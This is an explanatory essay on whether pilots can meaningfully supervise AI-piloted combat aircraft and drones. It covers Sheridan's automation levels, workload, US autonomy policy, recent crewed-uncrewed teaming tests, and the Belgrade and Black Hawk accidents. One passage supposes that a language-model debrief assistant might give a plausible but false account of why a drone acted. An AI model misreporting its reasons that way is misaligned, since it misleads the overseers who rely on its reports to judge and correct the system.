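# Can a Human Meaningfully Supervise an AI-Piloted Combat Aircraft?

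## The aircraft, the supervisor's job and what makes supervision meaningful

An AI-piloted combat aircraft is a military aircraft flown by software that chooses its turns, climbs and speeds. In some designs, the software also works out how to carry out a mission that a person has set. Some of these aircraft carry nobody, while others have a pilot on board who can hand the flying to the software and take it back. In both cases, air forces plan to keep a person in charge, usually a fighter pilot with other work to do. Psychologists and engineers were studying how people supervise automation in process plants, airliners and missile batteries long before fighters were fitted with learning programs.

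*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi in defining AI as an engineered system that works towards objectives people have set, produces predictions, recommendations or decisions, learns from data and improves its own behaviour. An ordinary autopilot holding a heading does not meet this definition. The paper's larger complaint is that people argue about military AI as if it were one thing, when an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another. The complaint applies to aircraft because "AI pilot" can refer to two quite different arrangements.

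### Two kinds of AI pilot

In one arrangement, an AI flies the jet the pilot is sitting in, her "own-ship". In 2023 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had AI software fly a modified F-16, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over. A pilot in this position feels every turn, sees out of the canopy and has a stick within reach. She doesn't need a radio link to control the aircraft. But a software error can kill her, within seconds if the jet is close to the ground.

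The other is an AI that flies uncrewed aircraft, which the pilot commands from her own cockpit. The US calls this kind of aircraft a collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA. It is jet-powered, flies itself and takes high-level orders from a human, who is often in a nearby fighter. The pilot can't feel what the drone is doing. She follows it mostly through symbols on a screen, sent over a datalink, and sends her orders back the same way, all while flying her own jet. Because the drone has no crew, a crash is less serious, but a missile fired at the wrong aircraft is just as serious.

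The uncrewed kind is now entering production. In June 2026 the US Air Force awarded its first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, for the FQ-42 Vengeance, and Anduril, for the FQ-44 Fury (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It also awarded separate contracts for what it calls mission autonomy, the software that carries out the task (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). It picked six companies for that work, according to Ryan (2026) in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. Because the software is bought separately, identical airframes could run different companies' programs, and a pilot who had learned how one program behaves would then have to learn another.

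The Air Force expects the aircraft to begin entering service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 of them by 2032. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) describes that target as a step up from the service's recently stated plans. F-22 pilots will be the first to command the aircraft from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47. It is not clear how many aircraft each pilot will command, and the service has not settled how pilots will cope. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned at a conference on December 1, 2026, that "we risk drowning people in the data" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*).

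Other countries are developing similar aircraft. Britain's Royal Air Force has its own CCA programme, which defence minister Luke Pollard called a "guardian angel" and "attack dog" for crewed fighters, according to Aviation Week's *Royal Air Force's CCA Program Will Be 'Attack Dog' For Crewed Fighters*. Australia and Turkey have flown jet-powered designs, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Kızılelma respectively.

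### What the supervisor does

Suppose a pilot is flying an F-22 over the sea at night, with two armed FQ-44 drones forty kilometres ahead of her. She has told them to patrol a block of airspace and report what they find. Twenty minutes later, while she is on the radio to a tanker about fuel, the left-hand drone turns towards a radar contact. The contact may be an enemy fighter or a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment has failed.

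Her job is supervisory control, which means she sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed, instead of operating it by hand. Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer most closely associated with the idea, divided the work into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. The pilot planned the patrol on the ground and gave the drones their box. Now she ought to be monitoring, and within a few seconds she may have to intervene.

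Sheridan also graded automation on a ten-level scale, according to how much of a decision the machine takes over. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reproduce the scale in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory primer for the people who design and command air defence systems. Six of the ten levels are enough to show the range.

| Level | What the computer does | The drone and the contact |
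|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The pilot steers the drone herself |
| 4 | Suggests one action | The drone proposes a turn and she gives the order |
| 5 | Acts if the operator approves | The drone waits for her yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | The drone turns in ten seconds unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The drone turns and a message appears |
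| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | The drone turns and she may never know |

Military writers simplify this scale by talking about a loop. A human *in* the loop must approve an action before the system takes it, as at level 5. A human *on* the loop can stop the system, but it goes ahead if she does nothing, as at level 6. The difference matters most when the pilot is busy. If she is still talking to the tanker and doesn't respond, the drone holds off at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

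One aircraft can operate at several levels at once. The pilot might be on the loop for a turn and in the loop for firing a missile, so a claim that a human is "in the loop" means little unless it specifies the decision. Sheridan also distinguished between shared and traded control, which applies to the own-ship case. Control is *shared* when the pilot and computer handle different parts of the job together, such as the weapons and the flying. They *trade* control when one takes over from the other. This handoff may happen because the pilot wanted it or because the software reached the limit of what it can do.

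### What watching does to people

Workload is the mental demand of a set of tasks relative to what a person can handle. Researchers measure it through performance, through bodily signals such as heart rate, or by asking the person. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly she thinks she performed. She then picks the factor that contributed more to the workload from each of the fifteen possible pairs. The number of times she picks a factor becomes its weight, and the score is the weighted average of the six ratings.

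Suppose the F-22 pilot rates time pressure 90, mental demand 80, effort 70, frustration 60, performance 40 and physical demand 20, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 and 0. Her weighted score is 1,120 divided by 15, or about 75. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take a plain average, which for the same ratings is 60, so scores from two experiments are comparable only if they were calculated the same way. A low score also doesn't prove good supervision, because a pilot who has stopped paying attention to her drones will report an easy flight.

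The pilot needs situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose account is the standard one, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant things, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do next. The pilot reaches the first level when she notices that the left-hand drone has turned. She reaches the second when she understands that it turned because its software has classed the contact as hostile, and the third when she foresees that it will be in missile range in forty seconds. A screen that shows positions accurately may take her no further than the first level. An interface's transparency is how much it shows of the automation's state and reasons, and this largely determines whether she can reach the second level by glancing at the screen.

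Twenty minutes of uneventful patrol undermines all three. People who watch automation lose track of the situation and, over a longer period, lose the skill to do the job themselves. Hawley and colleagues, reviewing the research in 2005, found that the problems of supervisory control generally consisted of these two losses. Together they make up the out-of-the-loop problem, in which the person is slow or wrong when she has to take over. The "loop" here refers to attention. A pilot whose approval the drone needs is formally in the loop, but she can still be out of it in this sense if she approves whatever appears on the screen.

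Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about process plants and vehicles, is the classic statement of the difficulty. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, often the hardest ones. One of them is monitoring a machine that the designers installed because it does the job better than the operator does. Experiments on vigilance had already shown that even motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.

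The operator's other remaining task is to take control when something goes wrong. Skills fade without use, and an operator who mostly watches gets little practice. Operators take over in abnormal conditions, which require more skill than routine operation did. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training.

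If the drone has behaved perfectly on forty patrols, the pilot has good reason to finish her call to the tanker before checking on it, as long as the forty-first patrol resembles the others. She needs calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, and she can learn little from past patrols about a situation that never came up on them. A pilot whose own aircraft is flown by AI faces the same ironies with different cues. She will easily notice an unexpected turn because she feels it in her body, but it is harder for her to know whether the turn is a mistake.

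### What US policy asks for

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The first version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), contains the same phrase, but with "shall" in the sentence where the current version has "will". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reuse of the phrase a missed chance to clear up an ambiguity.

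The ambiguity is deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. The primer adds that human judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The directive defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A supervised weapon, whose operator can watch and halt an engagement, lies between the two.

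So the pilot could satisfy the directive by approving the contact as a target, or perhaps by sending armed drones into a defined area where she had good reason to expect only enemies. The directive's key sentence is about the use of force, so it doesn't settle whether she can supervise the flying. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms. Allied wording is no more precise. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

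The American sentence had not changed by the summer of 2026. The Congressional Research Service, in March, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, both date the directive's last update to January 2023. But according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue a revised directive and ordered a review every year after that. The 90 days ran out on September 3. News reports through early December mention no new text, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or reissued the directive quietly.

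According to CSIS, the memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people must be able to monitor what a system does and correct it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) keeps commanders, directors and agency heads accountable. But a pilot can be accountable for a drone that she had no practical means of stopping.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved more specific draft legislation. According to Liang, it would require systems to allow for supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or end the action, a fail-safe route to manual control, adequate monitoring data and records of how the system chose its targets. Liang thought its passage through the full Congress was uncertain. The existing directive already requires adequate training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. Together, the two lists cover most of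 what a supervisor needs, but neither covers how many seconds she will have.

### A test for meaningful supervision

The psychology implies a more demanding standard than "appropriate". Supervision is meaningful if the supervisor has a working link and enough knowledge, time, authority and competence for her intervention to improve the outcome. She needs all of these, and the F-22 pilot can lose any one while keeping the rest.

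The supervisor may not know enough to judge the drone's decision, even if she can see it turning, has a minute to act and has a working abort button. The drone's own software labelled the contact "hostile" on her screen. If she has no other evidence about the contact, she can only accept that label or guess that it is wrong.

Even with a second source, such as her own radar, the supervisor can run out of time. Suppose the drone allows ten seconds for a veto. She needs four seconds to break off the radio call and look down, five to read the display, three to work out what it means and two to press the button, for a total of fourteen. She can have even less time when the AI is flying her own aircraft. A jet descending at 250 metres a second from 1,000 metres reaches the sea in four seconds.

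A supervisor can have a button for stopping an attack and still lack the authority to stop it. Mission rules might reserve an abort for a commander in another aircraft, or the software might accept "hold" only before an attack has begun. Authority can also depend on policy alone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable of acting fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones only because policy requires it. A new order could remove the human decision from such a weapon without any change to the hardware.

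Supervising a drone also depends on the communications link. CSIS notes that electronic warfare, terrain, distance and the curve of the Earth can each cut a drone off from its operator. A pilot who understands the situation and makes the right decision then can't act on it. One answer is tethering, a rule that the aircraft must stay linked to a human controller and go home or hold if the link fails. Tethering prevents unsupervised attacks, but it also lets an enemy with a good jammer send the drones home. An AI flying the pilot's own jet needs no radio link to her, but she does need a reliable way to switch it off.

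A lack of competence is harder to notice. Suppose the pilot sees the problem in time and orders the left-hand drone to break away, but the turn takes it across the path of the other drone. She had every means of control but had never practised using them together. In 2005 Hawley and colleagues wrote that in many settings, including air defence, nobody understood well what the supervisor's role involved or how to prepare trainees for it.

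The last clause of the test, that stepping in must improve the outcome, is the easiest to forget, because an intervention looks like supervision whether or not it helps. Suppose the drone makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. A good supervisor catches 8 of the 10, but because she is busy and has only a partial view, she also overrules 5 per cent of the 990 correct decisions, spoiling about 50. Her supervision does more good than harm only if catching a mistake matters more than about six times as much as spoiling a correct decision. That is clearly true if the mistakes are missiles fired at friendly aircraft and the spoiled decisions are turns made half a minute late. If both are routine manoeuvres, the aircraft would do better without her. Her supervision also becomes harder to justify as the software improves. If the drone got only one decision in 1,000 wrong and she supervised it the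 same way, she would catch fewer than one mistake on average and still spoil about 50 correct decisions.

Whether a human can meaningfully supervise the aircraft therefore depends on the decision. A pilot with a minute to think and her own radar might meaningfully supervise a drone's choice of target, yet have no useful part in how it avoids a collision on the same night. Much of the disagreement about AI-piloted aircraft is over how many important decisions a human can supervise as she does the choice of target, and what to do about the others.

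One camp holds that supervision works if the pilot gives the aircraft tasks and limits and leaves the manoeuvres to the software. A second considers supervision in flight largely nominal, and holds that having a human supervisor can cost more, or be less safe, than letting the aircraft act alone within limits people set beforehand. A third would allow the aircraft only as much autonomy as a person can actually supervise.

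## The case that a pilot can supervise by commanding instead of flying

The people building these aircraft expect the F-22 pilot to give her drones orders and check the results, as she would with a human wingman, rather than follow every turn. On this view, much of the difficulty of supervision comes from asking a person to monitor flying that is too fast for her to follow. If the software does the flying, she has fewer decisions to make and more time for each.

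### Who decides what

DARPA set out this division of labour in Air Combat Evolution, or ACE, the programme behind the X-62A dogfights. According to DARPA's *ACE*, a human may set the overall strategy for an engagement, select and rank the targets and choose the best weapon for each, while the software handles the details of manoeuvre and engagement tactics. The pilot becomes a "mission commander" who focuses on the wider air battle while her own aircraft and the drones teamed with it fight individual engagements. The scheme therefore covers AI pilots in both crewed aircraft and drones.

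Suppose two enemy fighters appear north of the F-22 pilot's patrol area. Under ACE's hierarchy, she decides to fight instead of withdrawing, assigns the nearer fighter to the left-hand drone and tells it to use a missile. The software chooses the approach angle, the speed and how to respond when the enemy turns. Her decisions may stand for a minute or more, while the software has to update its own many times a second.

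This should lower her workload because flying takes continuous attention and giving orders doesn't. If an order takes her eight seconds and each of two drones needs one every two minutes, giving orders uses 16 seconds in every 120, or about 13 per cent of her time. Looking at each drone for three seconds in every fifteen would use another 40 per cent. Most of the saving therefore depends on how rarely she feels she has to look, which helps to explain why DARPA emphasized trust so heavily. It wanted pilots to be able to trust the software in close-range dogfights before moving on to fights beyond visual range, and it planned to measure and calibrate that trust.

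Design has relieved overloaded pilots before. *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (Penney, 2022) says that McDonnell's engineers gave the F-4 fighter of the 1960s a second cockpit because they feared one person couldn't fly, work the radar and fire its missiles. Better cockpit design and processing later let the Air Force put a single pilot in the more advanced F-15. Britt Hurst, a former F-15 pilot at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, expects the next change to turn the cockpit into a "command and control station", as he put it in Task & Purpose's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots*. The F-15 precedent is only partly reassuring, because its designers simplified the work of operating one aircraft, whereas a CCA gives the pilot new work.

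### The wingman comparison

Fighters usually fly in twos or fours under a flight lead, who tells a wingman which target to take but not how to move the stick. Jason Clark, who led work on autonomous missions at Raytheon, wanted pilots to be able to direct drones with no more effort than they now spend talking to human wingmen, according to The War Zone's *How Fighter Jet Pilots Could Stop Worrying*. His colleague Steve Fino thought even voice control would be fairly easy, because tactics manuals already specify most of what pilots say to each other. He conceded that an excited pilot in a dogfight might not stick to the manual.

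Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, a think tank that favours air power, also recommends human formations as the model. Decades of practice have fitted their procedures to the way people behave. But *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* (Penney 2022) lists qualities of a good wingman that add up to a lot to reproduce in software. A good wingman shares the lead's priorities and picture of the battle, passes on important information in time and defers to the lead. The lead can also anticipate what the wingman will do. Penney calls machine-learning programs notoriously opaque, and a pilot who doesn't know why a drone acts as it does can't predict its next action.

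A human wingman also supervises himself. He may question an order, or warn the lead that the contact she has assigned him looks friendly. She can supervise him lightly because a second trained person is checking the same decision. If the drone's software can't flag such problems, supervising the drone just as lightly is riskier.

Unlike a human wingman, an AI-piloted aircraft can switch to different decision-making software in mid-flight. On February 24, 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A, the prototype of the FQ-44, flew with Shield AI's mission software and then switched to Anduril's own without landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's experimental CCA unit, described mission software as "essentially the pilot in the seat". Being able to swap the software helps the Air Force improve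 it quickly, but the supervisor may have some relearning to do after each update.

Pilots learn about one another partly through debriefs, and Jensen's unit wants to debrief its drones too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*, he described asking a large language model what the autonomy did at a given moment and why. Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes such an assistant, which the MIT lab is working on with the unit. This could help a pilot predict the drone's behaviour on her next flight. But it comes too late to help with the contact she had to judge in ten seconds on her last flight, and the language model could give a plausible but false reason for what the drone did.

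### One order, from touch to turn

Several of the American tests used Bashi, a tablet program made by the Boston company Autonodyne. Autonodyne's *Autonomy Behaviors* lists the ready-made tasks that the company's software offers. The list shows how little a pilot might need to specify, though it covers boats and small drones as well as jets, so the fighter version may differ.

To make the left-hand drone wait at a point twenty kilometres to the north, the F-22 pilot selects the drone, chooses "Loiter" and touches the point on a map. She can set the altitude, the length of each leg and the direction of turn, or leave them at their defaults.

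The order then travels over a data link to the drone's mission software. This software turns it into manoeuvres, so the pilot never specifies a bank angle or a throttle setting. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, US Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming with MQ-20 Avenger*, the software does this using mission logic, constraints and control laws that engineers have validated beforehand. Separate flight software handles the basic operation of the aircraft and keeps it safe.

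The pilot's screen shows the name of the drone's current task. Autonodyne uses the same word for the command and the activity, so she has only one vocabulary to learn. She can see from "Loiter" what the drone is doing, but not whether the place she chose has become dangerous.

Autonodyne is also developing software that strings tasks together and proposes a plan. The operator can approve, change or reject the plan, and if she does nothing, it goes ahead. On Sheridan's scale, this looks like level 5 when she is paying attention and level 6 when she isn't. Collins showed something similar in a mock cockpit in 2022. A Task & Purpose reporter "flew" with six simulated drones, one of which lost the sensor it needed for jamming. With a few touches, Hurst put it into a holding pattern and gave its job to another drone. The software also estimated the chance of success and recommended fixes, which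 the pilot could execute or override. Hurst acknowledged that the pilot would always have to back up the system's recommendation mentally. To do that, she needs much of the knowledge she would need to make the plan herself.

One touch can also give the software the choice of target, which ACE's hierarchy assigns to the human. Autonodyne's "Strike" task has a vehicle circle an area, search for targets and attack one that it finds. Software for this kind of job already works in tests. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Makes Another Autonomous Aerial Intercept in Company-Funded Demo with MQ-20 Avenger* describes a drone that tracked a live target, calculated an intercept and simulated a shot without human intervention. Whether the pilot chooses the targets therefore depends on which commands her air force lets her use.

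For now, the US Air Force keeps a person involved in firing. When a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 missile at a digital target in July 2026, the service emphasised that it had retained human oversight of weapon release. It scrutinises the flying much less closely. According to Janes, Anduril describes its operator as "on the loop" but not in it.

### What the demonstrations tested

Companies and the Air Force have repeatedly shown that a person in one cockpit can direct another aircraft. The table lists the main demonstrations from 2024 to October 2026. The MQ-20 Avenger is an older General Atomics jet drone that stands in for a CCA.

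| Date | Commander | Aircraft commanded | How the orders were given | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Battle manager in an L-39 | Two L-29s | Touchscreen | Attack two mock enemy jets |
| February 13, 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight | One MQ-20 | Bashi tablet | Manoeuvre, change waypoints, patrol, engage a simulated threat |
| Spring 2026 | F-35 pilot on the ground | One MQ-20 | Bashi tablet and satellite link | Manoeuvre, change waypoints, send back track data |
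| Early October 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight | One YFQ-44A | High-level directives from the cockpit | Manoeuvre and carry out simulated combat tasks |

The 2024 test came closest to ACE's division of labour. Lockheed Martin ran it with the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory (2024), using old jet trainers as stand-ins for drones. The battle manager assigned the targets, and two AI-controlled L-29s worked together to defeat them. Both sides' weapons and sensors were simulated. The War Zone reported that it was the third test in a series and the first with a live human overseeing the AI's actions. The battle manager probably didn't have to fly either, because a photograph in The War Zone's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* shows the touchscreen from an earlier Lockheed test in the back seat of an L-39.

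An F-22 has one seat, so its pilot must fly the jet and command a drone at the same time. In October 2025, Lockheed, General Atomics and the radio maker L3Harris tested this with an MQ-20. For the February 2026 flight, Autonodyne (2026) gives the date and the commands sent by tablet, and General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) also describes a task against an airborne threat. Neither company reports how well the pilot flew the F-22 while using the tablet, or what she noticed about the drone. She directed only one drone.

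In the F-35 test, the MQ-20 flew for three and a half hours, but the F-35 was on the ground, as both Autonodyne (2026) and General Atomics (2026) state. The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (2026) found it unclear whether the fighter later joined the drone in the air. The test showed that orders could pass from an F-35's cockpit over a satellite link to a distant drone, but not whether a pilot could give those orders while flying.

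The October 2026 flight replaced the stand-in with a real CCA. The Air Force described the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" for a single YFQ-44A (quoted in D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The combat tasks were again simulated, so no opponent was trying to deceive the drone or shoot it down.

No account of these four tests reports jamming of the link between pilot and drone or gives a workload measure such as a NASA-TLX score. In May 2026 the Operator Performance Laboratory (2026) shared Lockheed's summary of another flight, in which one aircraft commanded two stand-in drones against virtual threats. The summary says that autonomy can cut pilot workload but gives no figure. Lockheed Martin (2025) likewise calls its cockpit interfaces "simple and intuitive".

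Some of the builders' own experience weakens this case. Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice-president, tried using a tablet in a jet and said "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about a second aircraft. John Clark, then head of Lockheed's Skunk Works, said touch devices were perhaps the fastest way to start experimenting but might not be the final interface. Commands built into the fighter's own displays could well be easier to use, but that too needs measuring.

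Developers have tried commanding several aircraft at once, though mostly with stand-ins. Besides the Iowa flights, the US Navy flew two autonomous target drones linked to a simulated battle and a pilot interface (NAVAIR, 2026). Fino said in 2022 that one pilot had essentially been controlling four drones in a programme for a customer he wouldn't name. Stassis (2026) reported in November that CCAs had flown in formation for the first time, using tactics for combat beyond visual range. Flying in formation shows that the drones can work with each other, which helps the supervisor somewhat, but it doesn't show how much information she can absorb from them, the problem behind General Cropsey's warning about drowning people in data.

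### Would she catch a mistake?

A successful demonstration shows that a pilot can send an order and a drone can carry it out. Supervision also requires the pilot to notice when the drone is doing something wrong. The president of General Atomics praised the "flawless execution" of the February mission. If it was flawless, the pilot had no mistake to catch, so the mission did not test whether she would have caught one.

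Penney wrote in 2022 that "demonstrations are not enough", and quoted an Air Force operator who thought the technology was not much closer to being ready for war than PowerPoint. The aircraft have improved a lot since then, but better aircraft don't resolve Penney's other worry, that pilots would have no way to judge a drone's accuracy in real time.

The builders' strongest argument for command is that it requires less of the pilot than continuous monitoring does. She doesn't need to catch every mistake, because the flight software handles basic safety and the mission software can keep the drone out of forbidden areas. She would probably be too slow to prevent a collision anyway. Reserving weapon release for a human also focuses her attention on the decision where a mistake would do the most harm.

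It still leaves mistakes that look like competent flying. If the drone wrongly classifies a friendly aircraft as hostile, it may fly a perfect intercept within the drone's permitted area and with every system working. The pilot's approval is then the last safeguard, and she again needs evidence besides the drone's classification.

Raytheon's Clark suggested building trust by letting drones play the enemy in training, so that pilots could see them behave rationally and safely. That would teach pilots what normal behaviour looks like, which they need to know to spot anything abnormal. But if the drones never made a mistake, pilots wouldn't learn how much to trust them.

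A better test would include deliberate mistakes. Researchers could have a drone occasionally pursue the wrong contact or misread an order, without warning the pilot, while she flew her own jet through a demanding mission. They would record how many mistakes she caught, how quickly she acted and how many correct actions she overruled. This would take a fair number of trials, because even if pilots caught all of 30 planted mistakes, the usual 95 per cent confidence limit would still allow a true miss rate of almost 10 per cent. Much of the testing could happen in a simulator, where a missed mistake would endanger no one. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* calls for more studies, war games and experiments on how to command these aircraft, and Autonodyne says the Air Force is now turning to expanded flight tests and developing tactics.

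## The case that in-flight supervision is nominal and autonomy can be cheaper or safer

Some critics would expect the F-22 pilot to miss many planted mistakes, and they doubt that better displays would help much. She has ten seconds to veto the drone's turn towards the unknown contact while she flies her own jet and talks to a tanker. They think this is one of the worst moments to ask anyone for a life-and-death judgement. They want people to decide beforehand what the drone may attack, prove that it can do the job reliably, and then let it act alone.

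### The steps of the argument

The case rests on four claims about supervision:

1. Combat often leaves the supervisor too little time to understand a decision and change it.
2. Stress and overload make her judgement worse in the time she has.
3. In that state she either approves whatever the software proposes, so that her control is only apparent, or overrules it and adds mistakes of her own.
4. Crews, data links, cockpit displays and training all cost money.

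The conclusion is that where the machine does better alone, people should choose its targets, set its limits and test it instead of supervising it in flight. But all four claims are about the supervisor, and none shows that the machine does better alone. An overloaded pilot may be useless as a check on a dangerous drone, but removing her would save some money and leave the drone just as dangerous.

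Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, said in December 2023 that people could watch what an AI was doing, but "if you try to intervene you are going to lose", according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. The claim that humans have too little time to intervene is plausible in a dogfight, but less obvious for the F-22 pilot's drone, which needs forty seconds to come within missile range of the contact.

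Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who flew F/A-18s for the US Navy, described the effects of stress in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article in the magazine Technology and Society. A pilot releasing a weapon has to put her aircraft in the right place while watching for enemy missiles. Research that Cummings cites found that people under such time pressure tend not to weigh all the relevant information. Moving the operator to a safe place on the ground removes the physical threat but not the time pressure or the volume of information, and the F-22 pilot has to cope with all three.

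An overloaded supervisor may also follow the software's recommendation without question, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, warns in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that simply placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. If commanders believe someone is checking the drone, they may deploy software they would not trust unsupervised.

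Still, a supervisor who is much less accurate than the drone can improve the result. Suppose the drone wrongly classes 1 in 100 friendly aircraft as hostile, and the pilot supervising it, judging alone, would misclassify 10 in 100. If her mistakes are unrelated to the drone's, and the drone fires only when both call the contact hostile, the risk to a friendly aircraft falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. She will also block some shots at real enemies. But if she can judge only by the drone's own label, her approval adds nothing and the risk stays at 1 in 100.

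### Certification in place of control

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons want people to keep "meaningful human control" over them. The Center for a New American Security (2015), a Washington think tank, noted complaints that the phrase was vague. Cummings (2019) asked whether it would be enough for a person to launch the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or whether someone must watch it until impact, with the power to abort. She thought that launching it was hardly meaningful control, and that people were likely to make mistakes if they had to monitor it until impact.

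Cummings proposed "meaningful human certification" instead, with two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior person decides that a target is legitimate under the law of armed conflict and sets the conditions under which it stays legitimate. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the military buyer must prove that the weapon can identify and engage such a target, respond to events during the attack and respect the rules of engagement better than humans would in similar circumstances. Cummings also wanted safeguards against hacking and an end to the US policy that protects weapons makers from liability for battlefield accidents.

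Cummings's example of a weapon that already met this standard was the Tomahawk cruise missile. It flies more than 1,000 miles to a fixed, well-mapped target, navigating by a reliable kind of scene-matching without machine learning. Nobody supervises it in any useful sense after launch. She judged it much more accurate than a pilot, and thought it made mistakes only when people chose the wrong target or entered the wrong data.

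She did not extend this to "dynamic" targets, which move or appear during a mission, and wrote that human control remained critical for them for the time being. Image-recognition software could identify a school bus standing on its wheels but fail when the bus lay on its side, and objects on a battlefield are often in odd positions. She did not assume that human control would always remain critical, and she thought that if a machine ever proved superior, there would be an obligation to use it.

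The F-22 pilot's contact is a dynamic target, so by Cummings's 2019 standard a human should still decide whether to shoot at it. Certifying the drone to decide for itself would require a commander to approve attacks on enemy fighters in a defined block of airspace for a defined period. It would also require the manufacturer to show that the software is more reliable than pilots at telling an enemy fighter from a friendly one with broken identification equipment. No public account of the CCA demonstrations describes such a test.

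### The embassy and the Black Hawks

Cummings built her argument on two accidents. The first was a strike on a building that planners had chosen well in advance. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA ‘Nominated’ Target NATO Mistakenly Hit* reported that CIA director George Tenet and defence secretary William Cohen blamed faulty targeting information and ruled out pilot and mechanical error. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that Beijing did not accept the American apology.

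For Cummings, the accident shows that human control over such a strike lies in approving the target. The crew delivered the bombs to the coordinates they had, and a pilot watching a weapon's camera in the last seconds before impact would have been poorly placed to correct a mistake in that approval.

But people failed at the approval stage, as Tenet explained in his testimony to Congress, the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The CIA wanted to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency and had its street address. An intelligence officer estimated its position with a land-navigation method too imprecise for bombing, and picked out the embassy instead, about 300 metres from the headquarters. (Cummings puts the distance at about 500 yards.) Three CIA meetings reviewed the target without questioning the method. Military reviewers then compared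 the coordinates with what an analyst had entered in a database, a check Tenet called circular. The databases still listed the embassy at its old address, some four miles away.

These people decided in advance, with weeks to look for independent evidence and nobody shooting at them, but they didn't use the time well. The several rounds of review were a weak check because they relied on the same bad data, as is the F-22 pilot's approval if it relies on the drone's label.

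The embassy case is also an argument for being able to stop an attack in flight. Another intelligence officer suspected the building was the wrong one and phoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. On the day of the strike he called again and learned that the aircraft was already on its way. His doubts never reached the senior managers who, Tenet said, might have been able to intervene in time. A pilot could not have found the error by looking at the building, but someone with new information and a line to the pilot might have prevented the strike.

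Cummings's other case involved moving targets. On April 14, 1994, two US F-15s patrolling northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. The crew of an AWACS, a radar plane that directs other aircraft, knew that the Black Hawks were in the area, but the F-15 pilots didn't. Cummings cites a government investigation that found 130 human errors behind the accident. She uses the case to show what happens when people have to identify a possible threat quickly, and as a reason to hope that machines could one day do better.

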